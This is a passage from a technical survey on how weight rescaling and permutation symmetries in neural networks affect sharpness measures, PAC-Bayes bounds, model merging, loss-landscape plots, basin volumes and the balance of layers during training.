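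Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. Rescaling every network drawn from Q leaves both averages unchanged, because it preserves the function each network computes, but it can change KL(Q‖P).

If Q is a Gaussian centred on the one-neuron network's weights (10, 0.1), with standard deviations 10% of those weights, and P is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation 1, the divergence is 54.1. Rescaling Q to (1, 1) lowers it to 4.6, mostly because the mean is much closer to zero. Since the bound is valid for any Q, we can use the lower number.

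Rouchouse and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. For a prior centred on zero with equal variances, they proved that one set of rescaling factors minimizes the divergence, and that adjusting the factors one neuron at a time converges to it. The algorithm can also adjust the factors of all neurons that are not directly connected together, so it can alternate between odd and even layers.

The experiments used fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters on MNIST, and a convolutional network with about 5.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half. This is roughly as expected, because with the best t the last two terms sum to √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2m)), which about halves when the divergence is quartered. Some bounds fell from above 1, where they guarantee nothing about an error rate,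 to below 1.

In principle, a bound can be tighter still if it compares distributions of path products and signs instead of distributions of weights. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that such a bound is valid and that its divergence is never larger than the smallest one achievable by rescaling. But they know of no practical way to compute it, because products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian and paths that share a weight are not independent.

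The table compares the measures of flatness and size at two points on the same orbit.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Survives layerwise rescaling | Survives neuron-wise rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | no | no |
| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Relative flatness, output layer | 1 | 1 | yes | only with standardized features |
| Rényi sharpness, one layer | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
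| Smallest Hessian trace on the orbit | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ½ | yes | yes |

### Do the repaired measures predict generalization?

In an early test of relative flatness, Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, to 110 minima on CIFAR-10 by varying the initialization, learning rate, batch size and optimizer. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap (test loss minus training loss) than the Hessian trace, the weight norm or a PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did. But the Fisher–Rao norm, the only other measure in the comparison that rescaling cannot change, had the weakest correlation.

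Tests on larger networks were less favourable. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on a range of modern architectures and datasets. They compared networks only with others of the same architecture and used the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank all the networks in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. According to Zhang and colleagues, adaptive sharpness had little or no correlation with generalization on the larger models and datasets. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) also cites this study as evidence that making sharpness invariant is not enough.

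Zhang and colleagues made the same type of comparison for Rényi sharpness. They trained ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and ResNets on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, optimizer and amount of weight decay. Rényi sharpness correlated strongly with the generalization gap, and more strongly than adaptive sharpness and the other measures they tried. But they reported the correlation for whichever order α gave the highest value, which biases the comparison toward Rényi sharpness, although they also searched over 13 step sizes for adaptive sharpness. Their rule for choosing α in advance from the shape of the Hessian's spectrum agreed with the best α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would fix α by this rule and then measure the correlation on new networks.

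Flatness may predict generalization only in combination with something else. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, who evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Two of these measures combined sharpness and the weight norm into a single number, and their rank correlations with generalization were only 0.36 and 0.40. Cheng and colleagues kept the two quantities separate and compared only pairs where one network was lower in both. If the two quantities were unrelated to the generalization gap, that network would have the larger gap about half the time.

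The size of the steps made a large difference. For a ResNet18 without batch normalization, the trace of the adaptive Hessian together with the weight norm gave the wrong order for 49.5% of these pairs, no better than chance. With steps whose standard deviation was 50% of each weight, the error rate fell to 3.4%. For VGG13, another convolutional network, it fell from 61% to 3%. So the loss further from the minimum was a good guide here, but the curvature exactly at the minimum, which most of the theory is about, was a poor one.

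The choice of complexity measure mattered most when Cheng and colleagues pooled different kinds of networks, in four mixtures that combined architectures, optimizers or datasets. With large steps, 2% to 7% of the pairs were in the wrong order under the function norm, compared with 8% to 31% under the weight norm. Output size may explain part of the function norm's success. The gap is a difference in loss, and under cross-entropy a wrong answer adds more loss when the outputs are large, so a network with larger outputs could have a larger gap without making more mistakes.

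Even the best combinations failed on a WideResNet without batch normalization, where the function norm put 28% to 32% of the pairs in the wrong order and all the other complexity measures did worse. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of the same two measures would fix this or a third factor is needed.

Lau and colleagues tested the LLC by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. Adding a penalty on the squared weight norm also lowered the estimate. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. The true values for ResNet18 are unknown, so its estimates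 are mainly useful for comparing similar networks. The experiments don't show whether the LLC predicts which of two networks trained with the same settings will perform better.

Vardhan and colleagues prove that the flattest minima generalize in one simplified setting. The networks have one hidden layer and enough neurons to fit all the training examples exactly. The inputs are Gaussian, the targets depend on only a few directions in the input space, and there are as many training examples as input dimensions.

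Their first theorem concerns bad solutions, whose incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. For ReLUs and m examples, the smallest Hessian trace on the orbit of such a solution exceeds the lower bound for all exact fits by a factor of order √m. So although rescaling can make good minima arbitrarily sharp, as Dinh and colleagues showed, it cannot make these bad solutions as flat as the flattest exact fits, at least when the bound is attainable.

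The second theorem guarantees a low test loss for every solution whose smallest trace is within a constant factor of this limit. It requires stronger assumptions, namely that the network can approximate the target very closely and that the label noise shrinks as the number of examples grows.

Vardhan and colleagues checked the theory by choosing incoming weights at random, with a controlled degree of alignment with the important directions, and solving for the flattest outgoing weights. When the target was a sum of five functions, each depending on one direction, the flattest solutions generalized. With ReLUs and a target that depended on a single direction, flatness predicted generalization poorly. Some badly aligned networks were very flat and had a high test loss. Flatness also failed to predict generalization for a target that depended on half of all the input directions. They did not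 train these networks, and they note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to reach the flattest solutions in general. They also cite constructions by other researchers, with discrete inputs, in which some of the flattest solutions do not generalize at all.

### Other changes of the weights

Rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. Take a hidden layer of n ReLU neurons with all incoming weights equal to 1. If one outgoing weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the network computes max(x, 0). It computes the same function if every outgoing weight is 1/n. With the training example x = 1, adaptive sharpness is 2 in the first case and 2/n in the second, or 0.02 for 100 neurons. No rescaling connects the two settings, because their path products differ. So with enough neurons, even adaptive sharpness can be made arbitrarily low without changing the function. The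 smallest Hessian trace on each setting's orbit happens to be 2.

The LLC withstands more, but the change of weights has to be smooth in both directions. Lau and colleagues give an example with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the truth, the LLC at w = 1 is ½. If f₂ is the truth, the LLC at w = 0 is only 1/16, because the loss grows like w¹⁶. The lookup table therefore counts as the simpler solution. If we used v = w⁸ as the weight instead, the model would contain exactly the same functions, but both coefficients would be ½. Lau and colleagues accept this. They describe the LLC as a measure of how hard a solution is for a particular model to specify, not of how complex the solution is in itself.

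With cross-entropy, a measure can also fall for reasons unrelated to the classifier's quality. Suppose the one-neuron network must label x = 1 as positive, and we use the logistic loss. The trace of the adaptive Hessian is 0.39 when aw = 1. Increasing aw to 10 lowers the trace to 0.009, although the network classifies every input as before. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Granziol, who found that the ordinary Hessian trace can be misleadingly small for networks with large weights, and that networks trained with a weight penalty can be sharper and still generalize better.

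Even a flatness measure that depends only on the network's function needs a reason to be connected with test error. In the usual argument for flat minima, the test loss is a copy of the training loss shifted slightly sideways. At a minimum with curvature κ, a shift of s raises the loss by ½κs², so the loss rises less at flat minima. Chen and colleagues object that nothing justifies this assumption. If the test loss instead differs from the training loss by an irregular amount at each point, a flat minimum can easily have a larger gap between the two losses than a sharp one.

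They propose that sharpness measures something else, namely how strongly a network's outputs react to changes in its inputs. Let W be the first weight matrix. Its product with the input x is the only way x enters the network, and this gives the inequality

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. At a minimum with zero squared loss, the average of the squared gradients with respect to all the weights is the Hessian trace, so a flat minimum with moderate weights cannot be very sensitive to its inputs. Layerwise rescaling leaves the right-hand side unchanged. In the one-neuron network at x = 1, both sides equal aw = 1 everywhere on the hyperbola.

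Low sensitivity helps only if nearby inputs should get similar outputs. To link relative flatness to generalization, Petzka and colleagues assume that small changes to the features do not change the correct label and that the training examples represent the data well. They tested the first assumption on artificial data with two classes, drawing 100 datasets of 500 examples for each distance between the classes. When the classes were far apart, relative flatness correlated with the generalization gap. As the classes moved closer together, so that neighbouring points often had different labels, the correlation weakened and then disappeared.

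## Distances, loss plots and basin volumes

Distance in weight space is a poor measure of how similar two networks' functions are. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the one-neuron network the same function, but they are about 9.05 apart. The weights (10, 0.1) and (10, 0.2) are only 0.1 apart, but (10, 0.2) gives outputs twice as large.

### Averaging two copies of one network

The straight line between two equivalent networks usually leaves their orbit. The midpoint of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is (5.5, 0.55), which has a product of 3.025 and a loss of about 2.05, although both endpoints have zero loss. More generally, the midpoint of (1, 1) and (c, 1/c) has the product (2 + c + 1/c)/4, which is above 1 unless c = 1. A plot of the loss along the line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) would show a high barrier, and someone reading it might conclude that the two networks were unrelated solutions.

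This is a practical problem in model merging, where people average the weights of several trained networks to combine their abilities in one network. *A Geometric View of Model Merging* works through our two-weight example without the ReLU, which makes the model linear. The scaling factor can then also be negative, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equivalent, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. The proposed remedy is to average orbits instead of weights, which in this model means averaging the products aw.

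Permuting neurons causes the same problem. The network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) computes |x| with incoming weights 1 and −1. Swapping its two neurons doesn't change the function, but averaging the swapped weights with the original ones makes both incoming weights zero, so the output is zero for every x.

### Removing scale and order before comparing

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, put networks into a standard form before comparing them. Starting with the first layer, they divide each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by the norm of its incoming weights, and multiply its outgoing weights by that norm, so that every hidden neuron's incoming weights have norm 1. In the one-neuron network, this moves every point of the hyperbola aw = 1 to (1, 1). They also fix the norm of the last layer. This can change the loss but not a classifier's decisions,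 because the largest output stays the largest, so they study the share of misclassified training examples instead of the loss.

Next, they match the neurons of the two networks one layer at a time, choosing the ordering of the second network's neurons that gives the largest total dot product between matched weight vectors. This is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Going layer by layer does not guarantee the best overall match, but it recovers the right order when one network is a shuffled copy of the other. Finally, since each neuron's weight vector now lies on a sphere, they connect the networks by arcs along the spheres rather than by a straight line.

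Pittorino and colleagues tried this on fully connected and convolutional networks for image classification. They trained the networks with three methods, chosen to produce flat, ordinary and sharp solutions, and recorded the error barrier between pairs of solutions, meaning the highest training error on the path connecting them. Matching the neurons lowered the barriers the most. Normalizing the scale mainly corrected the shape of the error curve along the path, which then looked flatter near the flatter endpoint. In the standard form, flat solutions were consistently closer to each other than sharp ones.

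Removing these symmetries did not remove every barrier. For VGG16, a large convolutional network, the training error still rose to around 20% between two flat solutions. The error stayed below 0.1% when Pittorino and colleagues used a path with one bend, at a midpoint they had trained further until it fit the data.

Deng and colleagues measured the separate effects of scale and order on merging. They trained two small convolutional networks on different sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then chose the rescalings, permutations or both that brought the two networks' weights closest together. The table shows the averaged network's mean test results over five repetitions.

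| Alignment before averaging | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23 | 17.3% |
| Rescaling only | 2.21 | 18.4% |
| Permutation only | 1.57 | 43.6% |
| Both | 1.51 | 45.6% |

Rescaling alone hardly helps, because it adjusts the sizes of unrelated neurons. After permutation has matched the neurons, rescaling lowered the loss slightly in all five repetitions. On MNIST, the gain was negligible. The average of 200 networks, each trained on 50 images, classified 79.8% of the test images correctly with permutation alone and 80.0% with permutation and rescaling, compared with about 63% for a single network. Networks trained in the same way probably end up with similar scales, which would leave little for rescaling to correct.

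Other merging methods handle permutation and rescaling together. *Symmetry-Aware Graph Metanetwork Autoencoders* (Boufalis, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second neural network, whose architecture respects both symmetries, to bring weights into a standard form. The attention layers in transformers also have larger symmetries, although *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that some ways of encoding word positions restrict them.

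Matched neurons are similar but not identical, so averaging them shrinks their weights. If two weight vectors of norm 1 form an angle of 60 degrees, their average has norm 0.87, so the averaged neuron tends to respond more weakly than either original. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Jordan and colleagues with showing that activations can still vary too little after alignment, and with a repair that renormalizes the activations. Very wide networks may not need alignment. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) cites evidence that averages of such networks increasingly behave like an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks.

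### Loss plots with filter normalization

A loss plot shows a slice of the loss around a minimum θ* by plotting L(θ* + αδ + βη) against α and β, where δ and η are two directions in weight space. If the directions are random and have a fixed length, rescaling the weights changes the plot. For example, adding 0.1 to each weight raises the one-neuron loss to 0.022 from the minimum (1, 1), but to 0.52 from the rescaled minimum (10, 0.1).

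Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, introduced filter normalization to correct this. A filter here means all the weights that produce one channel of a convolutional layer or, in a fully connected layer, one neuron's incoming weights. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction d, with an independent Gaussian entry for each weight.
2. Split d into filters in the same way as the network's weights.
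3. Multiply each filter of d by a positive number that gives it the same norm as the network's corresponding filter.
4. Repeat this for a second direction, and plot the loss along both.

In the one-neuron network, each filter is a single weight, so each step is proportional to the weight it changes, as in adaptive sharpness. The loss plots for the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are therefore identical.

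Li and colleagues used the method to re-examine the comparison between small and large batches. They trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images, and plotted the loss along the line through both solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution sharp, as Keskar and colleagues had found. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked wide and the small-batch solution sharp. The small-batch solution generalized better with and without weight decay.

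The size of the weights explains the reversal. Because this network uses batch normalization, the size of most of its filters doesn't affect its function. But a perturbation of fixed length still has more effect on small weights than on large ones. In a fixed number of epochs, training with small batches takes many more steps. Without weight decay, the weights grew throughout training, so the extra steps made them larger and the small-batch minimum looked flatter, while with weight decay the extra steps shrank them further and it looked sharper.

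In the filter-normalized plots, large-batch minima looked somewhat sharper than small-batch ones, though the difference was much smaller than in the original plots. The large-batch minima had higher test errors. Li and colleagues also tried matching the norm of whole layers instead of filters, but in one case the minimum that then looked flatter had the higher test error.

Filter normalization does not fully remove the effect of neuron-wise rescaling. In the earlier network, with two identical hidden neurons, all weights equal to 1, and target 2 at x = 1, the output filter is (1, 1), with norm √2. If its random direction points along the first weight, a step of α = 0.1 adds 0.14 to the output and raises the loss to 0.01. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes the output filter to (0.1, 1), whose norm is about 1, but its first weight now multiplies an activation of 10. A step with the same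 α then adds about 1 to the output and raises the loss to 0.5. The output filter contains weights from neurons with different scales, and a single norm cannot adjust for all of them. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) proposes a related measure that normalizes by both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix, and so accounts for outgoing weights as well as incoming ones.

Matching weight norms also does not control the activations. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that layer outputs in some networks still explode along filter-normalized directions.

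Even a well-scaled plot shows only two of perhaps millions of dimensions. Li and colleagues point out that the curvatures in such a plot are weighted averages of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the plot bends downward somewhere, the loss must have negative curvature there, but the loss can also have negative curvature where the plot looks like a bowl, as long as positive curvature outweighs it. They therefore computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues at each point of their plots. For DenseNet, a network with many skip connections, the most negative eigenvalue was less than 1% of the size of the largest positive one over a large region, so the bowl shape was not misleading there. Because of the averaging, the curvature along random directions is also a poor estimate of the largest eigenvalue, which may belong to a single direction nearly perpendicular to them.

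### The volume of a basin

The volume of a minimum's basin measures how much of weight space has a low loss around it. Suppose the Hessian at the minimum has positive eigenvalues h₁, …, h_P, and let T be the largest increase in loss we tolerate. A distance t along the i-th eigenvector raises the loss by about ½hᵢt², so the loss reaches the threshold at t = √(2T/hᵢ). To second order, the basin is an ellipsoid with these half-axes. Its volume is their product times the volume B_P of the unit ball in P dimensions:

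V = B_P (2T)^(P/2) / √(h₁h₂⋯h_P) = B_P (2T)^(P/2) / √(det H).

If one eigenvalue is zero, its half-axis is infinite, and so is the volume. This is correct for rescaling directions, because the full low-loss region also has infinite volume, but for other flat directions it can be an error of the approximation. For instance, the earlier example u² + v⁴ has a basin of finite volume, but the formula gives an infinite volume.

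Adding a positive constant to every eigenvalue makes the basin volume finite, and it works better than leaving out the zero eigenvalues. If two minima had different numbers of flat directions, leaving those eigenvalues out would mean comparing volumes of different dimensions, such as a length with an area. An L2 penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² adds λ to each eigenvalue, although it also moves the minimum.

A second constant comes from the distribution of the initial weights. Training is unlikely to reach weights extremely far from where it starts, so it makes sense to count them less. To keep the integral simple, replace the ellipsoid's sharp edge with a gradual one, so that a displacement δ counts with weight exp(−δᵀHδ/(2k)), where k sets the tolerance. If the initial weights are Gaussian with variance s², and we treat their distribution as centred on the minimum, we multiply this by exp(−‖δ‖²/(2s²)).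 The result is

exp(−δᵀ(H + (k/s²)I)δ/(2k)),

so the initial distribution adds k/s² to every eigenvalue. The repaired formula is

V ≈ B_P (2T)^(P/2) / √(det(H + (λ + k/s²)I)).

Suppose the two constants add up to 0.01 and T is also 0.01. At (1, 1) the eigenvalues become 2.01 and 0.01, which gives an area of 0.44. At (10, 0.1) they become 100.02 and 0.01, which gives an area of 0.063. The volume is now finite, but it differs by a factor of seven between two weight settings that compute the same function. Like the Gaussian in the Laplace approximation, the ellipse also extends along the tangent to the curve of minima, not along the curve itself.

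### Volume as a probability

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure a region without using an ellipsoid. Their measure is the probability that randomly initialized weights fall inside the region, which cannot exceed 1. They mainly use regions where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and those of the trained network is below 0.01. A point counts only if the divergence stays below this threshold along the whole straight line from the trained weights to that point.

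To estimate an ordinary volume, one can draw random directions, find the distance r to the edge in each, and average r^P. For the probability, Scherlis and Belrose instead integrate the Gaussian density along each line. In both cases, the longest lines account for most of the average. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a line 1% longer than another contributes more than 10^14,000 times as much to the ordinary volume. A sample is likely to miss the longest lines, so the estimate is almost always far too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often, using the Adam optimizer's record of squared gradients as a guide, and correct for this in the average.

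For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability at about one in 10^360,000,000. They also trained image classifiers to fit their training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. These "poisoned" networks ended up with smaller regions than normally trained ones, though their regions had been larger for much of training. The smaller final regions fit the volume hypothesis, the idea that training tends to find solutions that generalize because they occupy more of weight space.

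The probability still changes under rescaling, because a Gaussian centred on zero favours small weights. Suppose the two initial weights of the one-neuron network, w and a, are independent standard normal variables. The square where both are between 0.9 and 1.1 has a probability of about 0.0023. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 turns this square into a rectangle around (10, 0.1) with the same area and the same functions, but a probability of about 9 × 10⁻²². Scherlis and Belrose's formula for the description length of a region also depends on the size of the weights, because it includes the region's average squared distance from zero, measured in standard deviations, as well as its volume.

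Restricting the estimate to straight lines also makes it depend on scale. The set of all weights whose predictions stay within the threshold depends only on the trained network's function, so its total probability is the same for every point on an orbit. But straight lines from (1, 1) and from (10, 0.1) reach different parts of this set. Measuring the whole set would remove this dependence, but random lines from one point cannot measure all of it.

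### Small basins that generalize well

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used basin volumes to study why networks trained on more data generalize better. They trained networks of the same architecture on different amounts of data, always including the same small dataset, and measured the volume of the basin around each minimum using the loss on that small dataset. For each measurement, they drew 500 random directions, scaled them by filter norms, and found how far the weights could move in each direction before the loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1.

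On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on the small dataset had the largest basins and the worst test accuracy. Test accuracy on MNIST was 67.5% after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on all 60,000, but the more accurate networks had smaller basins when measured using the loss on the 60 images. Fan and colleagues conclude that minima with small basins can generalize very well, but that training on little data is unlikely to find them. More data shrinks the large basins of poor solutions faster than those of good solutions, until a good solution has the largest basin.

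A small basin does not by itself indicate that a network generalizes well. Adding mislabelled examples to the training data also led to smaller basins, and those networks generalized worse. When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the batch size, larger basins went with better test accuracy, in line with Keskar and colleagues. The relationship between volume and generalization therefore depends on what makes the networks differ, and it was less regular outside image classification. In modular arithmetic, the basin shrank steadily during long training while test accuracy rose from poor to good.

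Fan and colleagues say their volumes are not guaranteed to stay the same under rescaling, but they show that they do in the two-weight example. Straight lines from any point on the hyperbola cover an area of about 0.68 before aw leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. They leave open whether the volumes also stay the same in higher dimensions.

Rescaling generally changes the volume of the region around a minimum when the volume is measured without filter normalization. Rescaling is a linear map, so it takes straight lines to straight lines and the region around the original minimum to the region around the rescaled one. As in Dinh and colleagues' proof of infinite volume, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c multiplies the volume by c^(p−q), where p counts the incoming weights and bias and q the outgoing weights. In the two-weight example,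 p and q are both 1, so the area stays the same. The main MNIST network of Fan and colleagues has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has p = 785 and q = 128, so rescaling all 256 of them by c = 2 would multiply the volume by 2^168,192, or about 10^50,600.

Filter normalization removes this factor when a whole layer is rescaled, but not always when each neuron is rescaled by its own factor. Fan and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment without filter normalization and found the same ordering of the basins, with more variation between runs. The longest distance to the edge of a basin fell roughly as the number of training examples to the power −0.18 with filter normalization and −0.09 without it, so the exponent was less robust than the ordering.

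## How small initial weights keep layers balanced

A training run ends at only one point on a minimum's orbit. Under gradient flow, the starting weights determine which point, because each neuron's imbalance stays constant throughout training.

### The conservation law

Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. If we count the bias as an incoming weight, its imbalance is

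Q = ‖w‖² + b² − ‖a‖².

Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate equal to minus its entry in the gradient. By the chain rule,

dQ/dt = −2(w·∂L/∂w + b ∂L/∂b − a·∂L/∂a) = 0.

The bracket is the dot product of the gradient with the neuron's rescaling direction. It is zero because rescaling the neuron doesn't change the loss.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for networks of any depth with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear activations. Their proof also covers the kink at z = 0, because it uses only the identity σ(z) = σ′(z)z, which holds there whatever value we give the derivative.

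If there are no biases, the imbalances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the squared norms of consecutive weight matrices, so this difference is constant too. Du and colleagues prove the same for convolutional layers. For two consecutive linear layers W₁ and W₂, which have a larger symmetry, gradient flow conserves the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂.

### Which minimum training reaches

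In the one-neuron network, Q = w² − a². Each trajectory stays on a hyperbola of constant Q, which crosses the hyperbola of minima aw = 1 at a right angle and, for w > 0, exactly once. At the crossing,

(w² + a²)² = (w² − a²)² + 4(aw)² = Q² + 4,

so the sharpness at the end of training is √(Q² + 4). The table gives three examples.

| Start (w, a) | Imbalance Q | End (w, a) | Sharpness at the end |
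|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.05) | 0.0075 | (1.002, 0.998) | 2.00 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (3, 0.1) | 8.99 | (3.017, 0.331) | 9.21 |

All three runs have the same loss function and therefore the same curve of minima, and the Hessian is singular at every point on that curve. Each trajectory stays on its own hyperbola, which contains only one of these minima, so gradient flow cannot drift along the curve.

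Initial weights can be small without being balanced. In (0.1, 0.05), for example, one weight is twice the other, but the two end up nearly balanced after training. Multiplying all the starting weights by a small number ε multiplies the imbalance by ε², while the final weights must still be large enough to fit the data, so the imbalance becomes negligible relative to the weights. Large weights can also be balanced, and weights that start at (3, 3) stay balanced.

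Du and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with three weight matrices, trained by gradient descent with a small learning rate. They drew every weight with standard deviation 0.01. Because the matrices differ in size, their squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps they were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The difference between the first two changed only from about 9 to 9.9, but their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2.

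The starting imbalance can also determine whether training succeeds. Suppose the one-neuron network starts at w = 0.1, a = −0.05, so that Q = 0.0075. Since w² = a² + Q, w cannot fall below 0.087. The outgoing weight a can therefore become positive, and training reaches the minimum at (1.002, 0.998). If the network starts at w = 0.05, a = −0.1 instead, then Q = −0.0075, and a cannot rise above −0.087. The incoming weight w falls to zero first, and the neuron dies.

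*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) analyzes this obstruction for networks with one hidden layer. With a single output, gradient flow cannot change the sign of a neuron's outgoing weight if the neuron's imbalance is negative. Every orbit contains a point with the required imbalances, as long as no neuron's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, so the imbalances do not exclude any function these networks can compute. But gradient flow may be unable to reach that point from its initial weights.

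In one experiment, Nurisso and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons to compute −(x₁ + x₂), which requires a negative outgoing weight. Both outgoing weights started positive. Training failed when both imbalances were −0.1, but when one was +0.1, that neuron's outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the function. On a breast cancer dataset, small networks with more neurons of positive imbalance had lower test losses on average.

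### Is standard initialization balanced?

Du and colleagues write that common initialization schemes, including Xavier and Kaiming, start with small differences between layers. Whether this is true depends on the layers' widths.

Kaiming initialization, also called He initialization, sets the biases to zero and draws each weight with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its layer. A neuron with n incoming weights therefore has an expected incoming squared norm of n · 2/n = 2, whatever n is. If its own layer has n₁ neurons and the next has n₂, its n₂ outgoing weights each have variance 2/n₁. The expected imbalance is

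2 − 2n₂/n₁.

This is zero only if the two layers have the same width. Even then, the imbalance varies between neurons, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 when each layer has 512 neurons.

Classifiers usually narrow sharply at the end. If the last hidden layer has 512 neurons and there are 10 outputs, each of these neurons has an incoming squared norm of about 2 and an outgoing one of about 0.04, so the imbalance is about 1.96. Xavier initialization sets the variance of a layer's weights to 2 divided by the sum of its inputs and outputs. If the previous layer also has 512 neurons, this gives squared norms of about 1 and 0.04.

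This matters less the more the weights grow. Under gradient flow with He initialization, if the outgoing squared norm grows to 20, the incoming one will be about 22, and the neuron is nearly balanced. If the outgoing squared norm grows only to 0.5, the incoming one will be about 2.46, nearly five times as large.

The imbalance has the harmless sign here. Nurisso and colleagues found that in networks with one output, many inputs and many hidden neurons, both schemes almost never produce neurons whose outgoing weights cannot change sign.

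### Unbalanced starts and Path-SGD

The imbalance affects the course of training as well as its end point. The weights (1, 0.5) and (10, 0.05) give the same function, but gradient descent changes them differently. One step with η = 0.1 raises the product aw from 0.5 to 0.56 for the first pair. The same step moves the second pair to (10.0025, 0.55), which raises the product to 5.5, far past the target of 1.

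Path-SGD, the training algorithm of Neyshabur and colleagues, avoids this by giving each weight its own step size. It divides the gradient entry of a weight by a number γ, which comes from the paths that run through that weight. For each such path, one multiplies the squares of all the other weights on it, and γ is the sum of these products. In the one-neuron network γ is a² for w and w² for a, so with r = aw − 1 the updates are

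w ← w − ηr/a and a ← a − ηr/w.

If w is ten times as large and a is a tenth as large, their steps scale by the same factors, so the two networks stay on the same orbit. For example, a step takes (1, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.55) and (10, 0.05) to (11, 0.055), and the product is 0.605 in both cases. Calculating γ for all the weights takes no longer than processing one more training example per batch.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with SGD and with AdaGrad, a method that adapts each weight's step size to its past gradients. They used four image datasets and initialized each network in two ways, one of which used Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the neuron's number of inputs. They call this initialization balanced, meaning that all neurons have similar incoming norms, not that their imbalances are zero.

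For the other start, they drew 2,000 hidden neurons at random from the same network, possibly with repeats, and rescaled each one by 10c, with c drawn from a log-normal distribution. SGD and AdaGrad did much worse from the rescaled start, and in many cases their errors were too large to fit on the plots. The curves for Path-SGD were identical from both starts.

Path-SGD often also learned faster from the ordinary start, and sometimes reached a lower test error. On CIFAR-100, however, SGD generalized slightly better.

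Path-SGD makes training insensitive to imbalance but does not reduce it. In the one-neuron network, each update multiplies w and a by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant. Starting from (10, 0.05), Path-SGD converges to about (14.1, 0.071), where the sharpness is 200. Gradient flow from the same point would end with a sharpness of about 100.

### What finite steps do to the imbalance

Real training takes finite steps, and these change the imbalance. Let g_in be the gradient with respect to a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and g_out the gradient with respect to its outgoing weights. Expanding the squares after one gradient descent step gives

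Q_new = Q + η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²).

The term proportional to η is zero for the same reason as under gradient flow. In *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, Medeiros (2026) derives the same formula for whole layers.

For the one-neuron network the two gradients are ra and rw, so the formula becomes

Q_new = (1 − η²r²)Q.

The smaller weight has the larger gradient, so it catches up a little at every step. Hofmann (2026) uses this identity in *The Map Behind the Flow* to show that each finite step reduces the size of the imbalance in this model if r is not zero and η|r| is below √2. The effect is modest at small learning rates. From (3, 0.1) with η = 0.1, the imbalance falls from 8.99 to 8.95, and the final sharpness is 9.17 instead of 9.21.

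The effect is stronger if training starts near a minimum that is too sharp for the learning rate. In the earlier example with η = 0.25 and a start at (3, 0.34), the product repeatedly overshot 1. Each swing reduced the imbalance, which fell from 8.88 to about 6.4.

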